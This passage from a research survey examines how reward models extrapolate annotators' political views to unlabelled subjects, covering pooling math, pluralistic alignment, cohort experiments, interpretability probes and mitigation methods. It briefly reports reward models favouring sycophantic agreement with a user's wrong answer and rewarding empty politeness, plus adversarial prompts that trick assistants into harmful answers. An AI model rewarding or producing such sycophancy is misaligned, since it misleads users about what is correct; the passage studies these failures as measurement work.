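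Extrapolation is easier to defend when it is limited to subjects on which different kinds of people would probably agree, such as a new kind of fraud. To stay within that limit, a reward model would have to detect when people disagree, which the usual way of combining labels makes difficult.

### What pooling does

Developers usually pool labels, which means training one reward model on everyone's choices without recording who made them. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer answer Y by 5 units. The average benefit of choosing X over Y is

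0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so Y is better on average by 1.4 units. But a label records which answer someone chose, not how much they cared. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

Training on this reward would push the assistant toward X. The labels would be the same if the minority preferred Y by only 0.1 units, and then X really would be better on average.

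The result depends on people always picking what they prefer. In practice, people with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the labels carry some information about preference strength. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the benefits as scores, the majority picks X only 73% of the time and the minority picks Y more than 99% of the time. X then wins 44% of the labels, and Y scores about 0.24 higher.

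This correction has a limit, because people in the minority can't choose Y more than 100% of the time, no matter how strongly they prefer it. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit, and that option wins about 51% of the labels even if the other 30% always choose the other option.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result about pooling. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. When there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

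Borda count of A = average, over the other options B, of the probability that an annotator chooses A over B

The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any option any score. With two options, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, it may not. Suppose developers add a third answer, Z. The 60% rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

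| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Y now gets the highest score, although most people still prefer X to Y and nobody thinks Z is better than Y. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the rule, which can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here the change favors Y, which has the higher average benefit, but a different third answer could have increased X's lead. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers happened to include.

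Annotators can also exploit the rule. If X's supporters falsely reported preferring Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 40% and X would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is also its average percentile, meaning the share of options a person likes less than this one, averaged over people. So even an answer that someone desperately needs can't count for more than first place on that person's list. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on labels from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and seriously harms those who need the money. But if extreme preferences got their full weight, a small group with very strong views could outweigh everyone else.

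If personal differences between annotators amount to random noise of the same kind for every option, a reward model trained on their pooled choices still ranks options by average benefit. But no method can recover that ranking from choices alone in every case, even with unlimited labels.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the immigration answers in the cooking example, because it assumes that people have compared the options. But a reward model that correctly predicted how the pool would choose between those answers would have the same problem. It would favor the majority's choice even if the majority barely cared.

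### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator, which replaces the usual logarithmic penalty in training with one that counts only whether the chosen answer scored higher. The best solution therefore agrees with as many labels as possible. In the example with three answers, it would rank X above Y and Y above Z, as the majority does on each pair.

This recovers the ranking by average benefit if people's differences are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Ordinary training can fail to recover that ranking even then. When a score is a weighted sum of features, pooling people's choices tends to give less influence to those who choose decisively and more to those who waver.

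Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The reward model disagreed with the ranking by average benefit on about 13% of pairs with ordinary training, and on less than 8% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator did better even though the simulated people's differences weren't guaranteed to be symmetric. Real people may differ more than these did, since language models often understate how much opinions vary.

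The sign estimator would not help in the 60/40 case, where the differences are far from symmetric. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, X wins most of the labels, so the estimator also chooses X. It corrects a distortion in how training combines many pairs, but it can't recover how strongly people prefer an answer, because the labels don't include that information.

### Contested pairs that look settled

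Even if a majority should decide, a reward model ought to be less confident when the majority is small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

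Most of the disagreements were matters of taste or interpretation. In a sample the researchers examined, answer length contributed to 38% of MultiPref disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2 disagreements. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. On ordinary prompts, annotators may therefore disagree much more about style than about politics.

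Standard reward models gave similar score gaps to contested pairs and pairs on which people agreed. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a small gap could identify a contested pair, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the majority verdict made the models less confident about pairs on which people agreed, but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

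This result is compatible with the calculation for X and Y, where a 60/40 split gave a modest lead of 0.41, because that calculation assumes many labels on the same pair. The test used new pairs, so the models had to predict from the text whether people would disagree, which ordinary training apparently doesn't teach them to do.

AI annotators could make the problem worse. When asked to compare the MultiPref answers, a language model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. A developer who relied on its labels would see little sign that people disagreed.

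Padmakumar and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty is greatest on unfamiliar subjects. They compared a reward model's predictions with annotators' estimates of what ten people would prefer:

| Type of prompt | From datasets used in training | From other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Several acceptable answers | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The numbers are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. The immigration question belongs in the bottom right cell, where the model did worst. But that cell covers only 34 pairs and the one above it only ten, and the estimates came from three annotators. Padmakumar and colleagues then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and changed the training to require a wider score gap when those judgments agreed. This raised the lowest correlation from 0.25 to 0.38.

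Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where people disagree more. Zhang and colleagues' best models of this kind were about as accurate as standard models at predicting people's choices. They scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying contested pairs, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used such ranges to deal with conflicting instructions. Half of their labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Applied to immigration, this method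 would favor an answer that few people strongly disliked over one that most people liked. That might be a good policy, but adopting it still means choosing whose preferences should count.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is work on AI systems that represent differing values instead of a single average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

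- **Overton pluralism:** the system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a substantial part of the population would agree with it.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the system answers from whichever perspective a user or developer specifies.
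- **Distributional pluralism:** the system gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

An Overton-pluralistic assistant would answer the immigration question by setting out the main positions in one reply. A reward model could encourage this by scoring balanced answers above one-sided ones, without estimating its annotators' politics. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model to answer this way. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice can make a fringe view look as well supported as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest the assistant could say how much support each view has, though they note language models struggle with this.

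Distributional pluralism is hard to achieve by maximizing a reward. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to give X or Y at first, and a 60/40 split among people gives X a reward 0.41 higher than Y's. If β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 1, the assistant ends up choosing X 60% of the time, just as people do. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of X by 1.5 to the tenth power, and the assistant chooses X about 98% of the time.

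Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans, using a distance that is zero when the two match exactly. Post-training increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for a Gemma model. The comparison covers all of post-training, so the reward models may not be the only cause. Training on a population's survey answers might reduce the distance. The model would still have to extrapolate to new questions, though from a better sample of people, and Sorensen and colleagues consider it unclear how well the training would carry over.

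Steerable pluralism requires a reward model whose scores can change with the person or group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models among the methods for achieving it.

### Reward models that keep people apart

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case for separate scores with a question that splits people 51% to 49%. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while alternating between the answers in proportion to their support disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that adapts its answer to the individual user can do better than either.

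Their reward model gives each person a separate score for an answer:

r(person, answer) = w(person) · φ(answer)

Here φ is a list of features shared by everyone, and w is a list of weights for how much a particular person cares about each feature. During the main training, the model learns the features and each person's weights from many people's labels. For someone new, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, using 10 to 90 of that person's choices.

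Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated people who cared to different degrees about four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness. When the people who provided the training labels had fairly similar tastes, a pooled model predicted two of three new users about as well as the personalized model did. When their tastes were opposed, the pooled model did no better than chance, while the personalized model stayed about as accurate. The team also replaced the simulated people with eight public reward models, training on seven and testing on the one left out. With enough of that model's choices to adapt to, the personalized model matched or beat the pooled one.

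Under this formula, a model that learns someone's weights only from choices between recipes will use those same weights to score the immigration answers. Two people with identical tastes in recipes would then get identical immigration scores, even if they had opposite politics. The model no longer applies one outlook to everyone, but it still extrapolates separately for each person.

Pitis and colleagues' analysis helps to show which part of the problem personalization solves. They suggest that a reward model should first identify the context, such as who the user is, and then predict the preference in that context. The total error in the gap between two scores can't exceed

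error in predicting the preference in the true context + change in the prediction from assuming the wrong context

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which every pair of answers came with two contexts that led to opposite preferences. A reward model could only guess without the context, but a small model trained on such data was right more than 98% of the time when given it, though the examples were designed to be easy once the context was known. Telling the model what a user thinks about immigration would remove most of the second error, but inferring it from the user's recipes would not. They could infer a useful profile from 16 to 32 choices, much as value profiles summarize a person's ratings, but a profile can describe only the values that those choices reveal.

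In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, starting each from a copy of a general reward model and using labels from PRISM. Their method removes many of the pairs on which a country's participants agree with the general model, since these add little information about the country. It also gives less weight to pairs on which the participants and the general model disagree strongly, because Oh and colleagues consider these more likely to reflect errors or extreme views.

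With a small general model, accuracy on new PRISM choices averaged 58.6% before any country training, 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's labels and 63.4% with the new method. With a larger model, the best version of the method raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%. On choices where a country's participants disagreed with the small general model, models trained with the new method matched the participants just 29% of the time, and so usually sided with the general model. This is partly deliberate, because Oh and colleagues wanted to avoid models that exaggerated a country's differences.

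They also tested the models on international survey questions, which is a closer test of what a group's labels imply about other subjects. For Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, the average similarity between a model's scores and the country's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. The gain is large, but it may not come from learning about each country. The researchers compared each country's model with the general model, not with other countries' models, so training on any country's labels might have helped as much. Smaller gaps between scores could also increase the similarity, as in the earlier tests that matched reward models to demographic groups. The researchers chose these four countries partly because the method had worked well for them on PRISM. Many PRISM conversations are about values or controversial subjects, so some of the survey topics may not have been new.

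Modeling people or groups separately therefore prevents one group's preferences from canceling or overriding another's, but it doesn't reduce how far the reward model extrapolates. It may even make the model extrapolate more, because each person or group provides fewer labels than the whole pool. Modeling by group also risks stereotyping. Values vary widely within a country, and a Chilean user never chose the Chileans whose labels trained the model.

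The objection that annotators don't represent anyone is weaker against a personal reward model, because the model extrapolates from the user's own choices. The user can also correct it. A few choices between answers about immigration would give the model direct evidence of that person's views on a subject where it previously had no labels.

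## How can extrapolation from annotators be detected?

Whichever target developers choose, they need to know what their reward model already does on subjects that nobody judged. The most direct test is a cohort comparison, in which researchers train identical reward models on labels from two groups of annotators and compare the models on subjects that neither group judged. A finished reward model trained on a single pool of annotators is harder to test because there is no second model to compare it with, but researchers can still examine its scores and internal state.

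### Setting up a cohort comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether labels about cooking and code carry liberal or conservative views on immigration into a reward model. They could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit liberal and conservative annotators at the same time and in the same way.
2. Survey both groups about immigration and many other political subjects, and keep the answers out of training.
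3. Have both groups choose between the same pairs of answers about cooking and code.
4. Train one reward model on each group's choices, with the same base model and settings.
5. Have both reward models score opposing answers to the survey questions, and turn the scores into percentages with the Bradley–Terry formula.
6. For each question, compare the gap between the two models with the gap between the two groups.

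A gap between the models counts as positive if it points the same way as the gap between the groups, and negative otherwise. Then:

pass-through = average gap between the models / average gap between the groups

A pass-through of 0 would mean that no political difference carried over, and 1 would mean that the models differed as much as the people did. A value above 1 would suggest that the models had applied an exaggerated stereotype.

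Both groups have to judge the same pairs, which rules out most existing data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. They ask about specialized topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. Their choices therefore reflect both their tastes and the topics they chose. The country experiment with PRISM data had the same problem.

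Recruitment can also create a false difference between groups. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model 25 times on different samples of annotators. They compared how well it predicted each choice with and without that choice in the training data. In one dataset, Community Alignment, the model did much worse on new choices by people with at most a secondary education. But nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so something about that round could be the cause.

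Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized this trait of the annotators. However, the training data probably still included other members of the group, so a model that had learned what people in the group like should have predicted new members' choices well. The result may show only that the models memorized individual annotators' choices.

### Ruling out other causes

Two reward models can disagree on new subjects even if they learned from identical labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, and made five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different copies picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half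 the time. Models from the same copy agreed more often, but not always. A cohort comparison therefore needs several training runs per cohort.

Researchers can measure how large a gap arises by chance by dividing all the annotators at random into two groups and repeating the training. They should keep each annotator's choices together, because splitting them between the groups would make the groups look too similar. If only chance were at work, the real gap would be larger than all the gaps from 19 such divisions 1 time in 20.

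The experiment should also include more than one base model. Both groups' models share any leaning from their base model, so that leaning largely cancels in the comparison. But a gap that appeared with only one base model could be peculiar to that model's features. A range of model sizes would test claim 3, as long as the researchers check whether the pass-through gets closer to 1 as size increases, and not just whether the gap grows.

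Researchers can separate opinion from style by writing each side of the immigration question in both a formal and an informal style. The model's average preference between the two sides, across both styles, then measures opinion alone. The recipe pairs should still differ in style, because a model may infer its annotators' politics partly from a preference for formal recipes.

With these controls, the four accounts predict different results:

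| Account | Gap between the groups' models | With each side in both styles | Pattern across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred worldview | Larger than after shuffling | Remains | Follows the survey, including any unusual combinations of views |
| Task quality only | No larger than after shuffling | No gap | None |
| Surface features | Larger, if the groups like different styles | Disappears | Follows the style of the answers |
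| Left over from the base model | No larger than after shuffling | No gap | Both models lean the same way, and the lean can change with the base model |

A gap that remains after these checks could still come from a shared feature other than style. Varying the number of labels while keeping the rate of each choice constant, as described earlier, would help show whether the gap comes from such a feature or from an inferred worldview.

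If the result is null, researchers should also check that each model predicts its own group's choices between new recipes better than it predicts the other group's. If it doesn't, the groups' tastes in recipes may be too similar, or the labels too few, for the experiment to show anything about politics.

### How a small study would miss the effect

Suppose the groups' survey answers differ by 10 percentage points on average and the pass-through is one fifth. The models should then differ by 2 points on average. But the gap will vary from question to question, and in this example its standard deviation is 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the researchers need

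n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 15 / 2)² ≈ 440 questions

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With other numbers of questions, the chances are:

| Questions | Chance of detecting the 2-point gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 47% |
| 440 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A study with 50 questions would miss a real effect about five times in six. It would also exaggerate any effect it found, because a gap would have to be at least 4.2 points to count as significant, more than twice the true size. If only a tenth of the difference passed through, the researchers would need about 1,770 questions. The 493 survey questions that Elle used would be enough if a fifth passed through.

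Extra questions can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose that retraining both models with new seeds makes their average gap vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one pair of models, a test that allowed for this variation would detect the effect only 17% of the time, even with unlimited questions. Detecting it 80% of the time would take at least eight pairs. The country experiment trained only one model per country.

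All this training is expensive, so researchers might first try few-shot prompting, where they include some of each group's choices in a language model's instructions. This can understate the effect training would have.

### Scoring opposing statements

The simplest test of a finished reward model is to have it score matched statements from opposite sides of subjects that its labels don't cover. Fulay and colleagues did this with their political statements. They divided the difference between the two sides' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, so that reward models with different scales could be compared.

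Part of any lean may come from the base model, so researchers should subtract it:

lean added by training = reward model's lean − base model's lean

Because a base model doesn't produce reward scores, its log probabilities for the same statements can be used instead, standardized in the same way. They are an imperfect substitute because a long or unusually worded statement gets a low probability regardless of its politics.

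Christian and colleagues tested their measure of a language model's leanings on a model with a known leaning. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to favor ten words about authority, then checked which of several measures best recovered those words. Researchers could similarly train a reward model to have a political leaning and check whether the subtraction recovers it.

Comparing two reward models avoids the problem of different scales. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) compared a reward model trained on three datasets with a later version also trained on about 160,000 choices about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 Turbo labeled features of the texts, and the study estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Adding political lean to the features would show whether training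 on the extra choices had changed its effect on the score.

Subtraction can show that training added a lean, but not that the lean came from the annotators' views, because training on factual labels might also add one.

### Probes, and why a readable trait may not be used

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal state. To train a probe for annotators' politics, researchers need examples from both liberal and conservative annotators, but a finished reward model is usually trained on a single pool of annotators. They could instead train many small reward models on different groups, use those to train the probe, and apply it to a finished model with the same base model. If the probe worked, it would show that training had left information about the annotators' politics in the model's internal state, but not that this information affects scores on new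 subjects.

Xia, Tang and Li (2026) show in *Ideology as a Problem* that a model can contain information it doesn't use. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to classify tweets as left, center or right, and it labeled nearly all of them left, even though its internal states placed the three kinds of tweet roughly in order along one direction. A small correction based on those states raised accuracy from 45% to 66% without changing the model. However, this method measures the politics of a text, not of an annotator, and a reward model may recognize conservative writing equally well whoever labeled its data.

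Because a reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final internal state, researchers can check whether a concept points in the same direction as the weights. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured this alignment for six concepts in two public reward models, with 1 being a perfect match. In Skywork, it ranged from 0.25 for hedging to 0.34 for agreement. In ArmoRM, it never exceeded 0.08.

The directions for confidence and hedging both aligned positively with Skywork's weights, at 0.26 and 0.25, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The measured directions may therefore share something unrelated to either concept. A researcher who found that a "conservative" direction aligned with the weights should check whether a "liberal" direction aligns just as well.

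Nadaf also added each concept to Skywork's internal state and found that the score rose linearly with the amount added. For all six concepts, the slope was about 2.9 times the alignment, as expected if the addition went straight into the final weighted sum. In that case, adding a concept would raise the scores of both immigration answers equally and leave the preference between them unchanged.

Activation patching is a better test of cause. It replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from a different input and measures how the output changes. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also distinguishes probes, which find correlations, from patching, which tests whether a component affects the result. In Nadaf's experiments, the parts of the model that seemed to contribute most to a score were usually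 not the ones that changed it most when patched. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, though each average came from only three pairs of answers.

A reward model may have a trait that a probe fails to find. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) compared a reward model's internal states with typical states for qualities such as harmlessness. Some answers weren't close to any of these typical states, and it remained unclear how the model scored those answers.

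### Features that raise and lower the score

Probes can find only the traits that researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI used to find the persona feature in GPT-4o, can also reveal others.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an informal write-up, applies this method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The author searched for the features with the largest effect on the model's scores, then removed them one at a time. Saying "I don't know", repeating text and including web addresses lowered the score, while thanking the user and admitting a mistake raised it. In one example, removing the "I don't know" feature raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score without making the answer more useful.

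None of the reported features was a trait of the annotators. The penalty for web addresses looks like a surface feature learned from the labels, because a reader of the write-up counted 940 training pairs where only the rejected answer had a secure web address and 199 where only the chosen one did. But the search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences and favored features with large effects, so it could easily have missed a weak political trait. Removing the known features also left part of the score differences unexplained.

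Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to preference data before training a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained them on the differences between the two answers in each pair. They estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Using about four active features per pair, their predictions achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over random guessing.

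Some of the features they found relate to values. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. This could reflect the annotators' politics, or many of them may just have wanted ordinary travel or shopping advice.

Movva and colleagues also showed that a dataset can reveal preferences only about features that differ between its answers. PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond, while Community Alignment's differed more in content and values. Running this analysis before comparing cohorts could show whether the recipe pairs contain any differences on which liberals and conservatives disagree, but it can't show what a reward model would infer from those disagreements.

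Newer methods connect features more closely to scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so a small number of readable features produce each score. *SAFER* (2025) finds features related to safety and tests them by altering the training data. A similar test could remove the training pairs that most activate a political feature, retrain the model, and check whether its scores for responses about immigration change.

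### Traces of fine-tuning

Comparing a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning can reveal what it learned, even when it is reading text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned narrowly, for example to believe false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the differences between their internal states over the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words. They also added the differences to the model's internal state as it wrote.

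With this information and up to five exchanges with the models, an AI investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without it succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its differences translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". A trait can therefore be detected in these differences even if the training data never mention it.

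The traces also affected the models' predictions. When Minder and colleagues took the part of a fine-tuned model's internal state that carried a trace and replaced it with the original model's version, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training data.

However, they found few or no traces after the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Mixing unrelated text into narrow training data also removed most of the trace. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Preference labels from many people on many subjects resemble broad training more than they resemble a set of documents about baking, so failing to find a trace of the annotators would prove little.

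Comparing reward models trained on two groups of annotators might reveal weaker signs of extrapolation. Researchers could run both models on the same unrelated text and subtract one model's internal state from the other's. Because both models learned from the same pairs of answers, the effects of the subject matter would largely cancel, leaving the effects of the groups' different choices and of chance. To estimate the effects of chance, researchers could shuffle annotators between the groups, retrain the models, and repeat the comparison.

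### Changing the trait

The most convincing evidence that a reward model uses a trait would be that changing the trait changes the model's scores. The simplest test is to change a description in the prompt. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) had three reward models score the same answers to 127 questions with different descriptions of the user. The description accounted for 7 to 30% of the variation in scores. But one model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest.

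Those results show that reward models can respond to a stated trait, sometimes arbitrarily, but not that a model inferred a trait from its labels. The descriptions were also of users rather than annotators.

To test whether a reward model has inferred a trait of its annotators, researchers would have to change the model's internal state. They could measure the average difference between the internal states of the two groups' models from a cohort comparison, using recipes alone. If the models inferred a trait, adding this difference to the liberal annotators' model as it scores immigration answers should move its preferences toward those of the conservative annotators' model. The researchers would have to add it at an early layer, because adding it to both answers' final states would shift both scores equally and leave the preference unchanged. Random changes of the same size should have no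 consistent effect.

If the preferences moved as predicted, the models would have stored something about their annotators that affects scores across subjects. This might be the annotators' taste for formal writing rather than their political outlook, so the immigration answers would again need to be written in both formal and informal styles. A large change can also put a model into an internal state that no real text would produce, so researchers should check that small changes move the scores in the same direction.

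## How can the extrapolation be limited or directed?

A developer who finds that a reward model has extended its annotators' politics to new subjects can change the training labels, the model itself, the explanations it has learned for people's choices, or how training uses its scores. Researchers developed most of these methods for other problems, usually in assistants. Their results show what each method can do, but not how well it would work against an extrapolated worldview.

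### Changing the labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people about immigration. If 100 people each choose between the two immigration answers, their choices estimate their population's preference with a standard error of at most five percentage points. In the earlier recipe example, the reasoner needed about 10,000 labels to estimate the share of one type of annotator that precisely, and still had to know how that type would judge immigration.

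However, developers can't label every subject that users raise, and labeling only some political subjects could worsen extrapolation to the others. A choice between two immigration answers is much stronger evidence of someone's politics than a choice between two recipes. If the new annotators mostly lean one way, the reward model could use their immigration labels to score answers about guns or abortion, much as assistants trained on one political topic shifted their answers on others.

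Balancing the annotators removes the evidence instead, because opposite tastes in recipes then cancel out. Developers with an unbalanced pool can get the same effect by giving some labels more weight. If 60% of the labels come from right-leaning annotators and 40% from left-leaning ones, counting each left-leaning label 1.5 times restores the balance. This makes the results less precise, as a standard formula from survey statistics shows:

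effective number of labels = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100 labels split 60/40, the effective number is 120² / 150 = 96, so the reduction is small. For a 90/10 split, each minority label needs a weight of 9, and the effective number falls to 180² / 900 = 36. The reward model would also learn the personal quirks of the few people who gave the minority labels as if those quirks were typical of their side.

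To balance a pool of annotators politically, developers have to ask them about their politics, and they can balance only the traits they ask about. A pool with equal numbers from the left and right might still consist mostly of young graduates. Balancing also does not correct a leaning the base model already had.

A third option is to mix in examples unrelated to the slanted subject. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* retrained GPT-4.1 on its 200 left- or right-leaning economics answers plus 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. Across ten other subjects, the left-leaning model's average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10 but remained clear on all ten. The right-leaning model's average shift fell to 0.02 and remained clear on two subjects, the environment and science. On a separate test for extreme answers, mixing brought the right-leaning model about 70% of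 the way back to the original model's score but hardly changed the left-leaning model's score.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so dilution did more to weaken the training that pushed against this leaning. If so, dilution moves a model partway back toward the base model's leaning rather than making it neutral.

Mixing may help reward models less, because many preference datasets already cover a wide range of subjects. The added labels would also need to be neutral, which is hard to guarantee. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training only on factual labels.

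### Changing the model

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that affect its politics on every subject and prevent training from changing them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called InhibitFT. They used the political answers that Chen, He and colleagues had collected on six topics, and four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

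1. For each topic, fine-tune one copy of the model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. Measure how much each neuron's activity differs between the two copies as they write, and select the neurons with the largest differences. (A neuron here is a single unit in one of the network's layers.)
2. Treat the neurons selected for all six topics as general political neurons, and the rest as specific to a topic. The general ones made up about 4% of the neurons examined.
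3. Fine-tune the original model on one topic with the general neurons frozen, so that training can change only the others.

To check that the general neurons mattered, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning model into the original model as it wrote. The original model moved right on all the topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mostly affected only that topic.

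They then measured how far right-leaning training on one topic moved the model on the other five. The table shows the root-mean-square change for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where fully left-leaning answers score −1 and fully right-leaning ones +1:

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General political neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
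| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the average spread to other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, while the model still moved as intended on the training topic. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20% for each of the four models, which in three of them matches a drop of 0.2 points on the stance scale. Relative to the original spread, the reduction was 33 to 40%, so most of the spread remained.

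Much of the spread returned when the researchers froze more neurons by loosening the selection rule from the top 5% of neurons for each topic to the top 25%. They suggest that the looser rule separates the two types of neuron less precisely. But the larger frozen set should include all the neurons in the smaller one, so training may have changed the model's general stance in other ways. The researchers also tested the method on the same six topics they used to choose the neurons, so it might work less well on a new one.

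Freezing the political neurons inside the base model would not be enough on its own, because a reward model's last layer starts with random weights and developers have to train it. During training, this layer can learn to raise or lower the score according to those neurons' activity, so developers would also have to restrict the last layer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, offer such a restriction, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. It works on a finished reward model. To remove a bias against hedging, for example, they collect pairs of answers that differ only in an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". They average the model's final internal states for the hedged answers and for the direct ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from the internal state h of every new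 answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the score is a weighted sum, w · h, this is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w · p) p. The score then no longer depends on how far an answer lies along p, but depends on everything else as before.

The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and the order of answers in most of the five reward models tested. In the oldest model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing all three biases lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

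To test for sycophancy, the researchers asked questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five models favored the wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The method also couldn't easily remove the reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models.

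Is a worldview simple enough to remove this way? Removing p lowers the gap between the two immigration answers by

(w · p) × (p · (h₁ − h₂))

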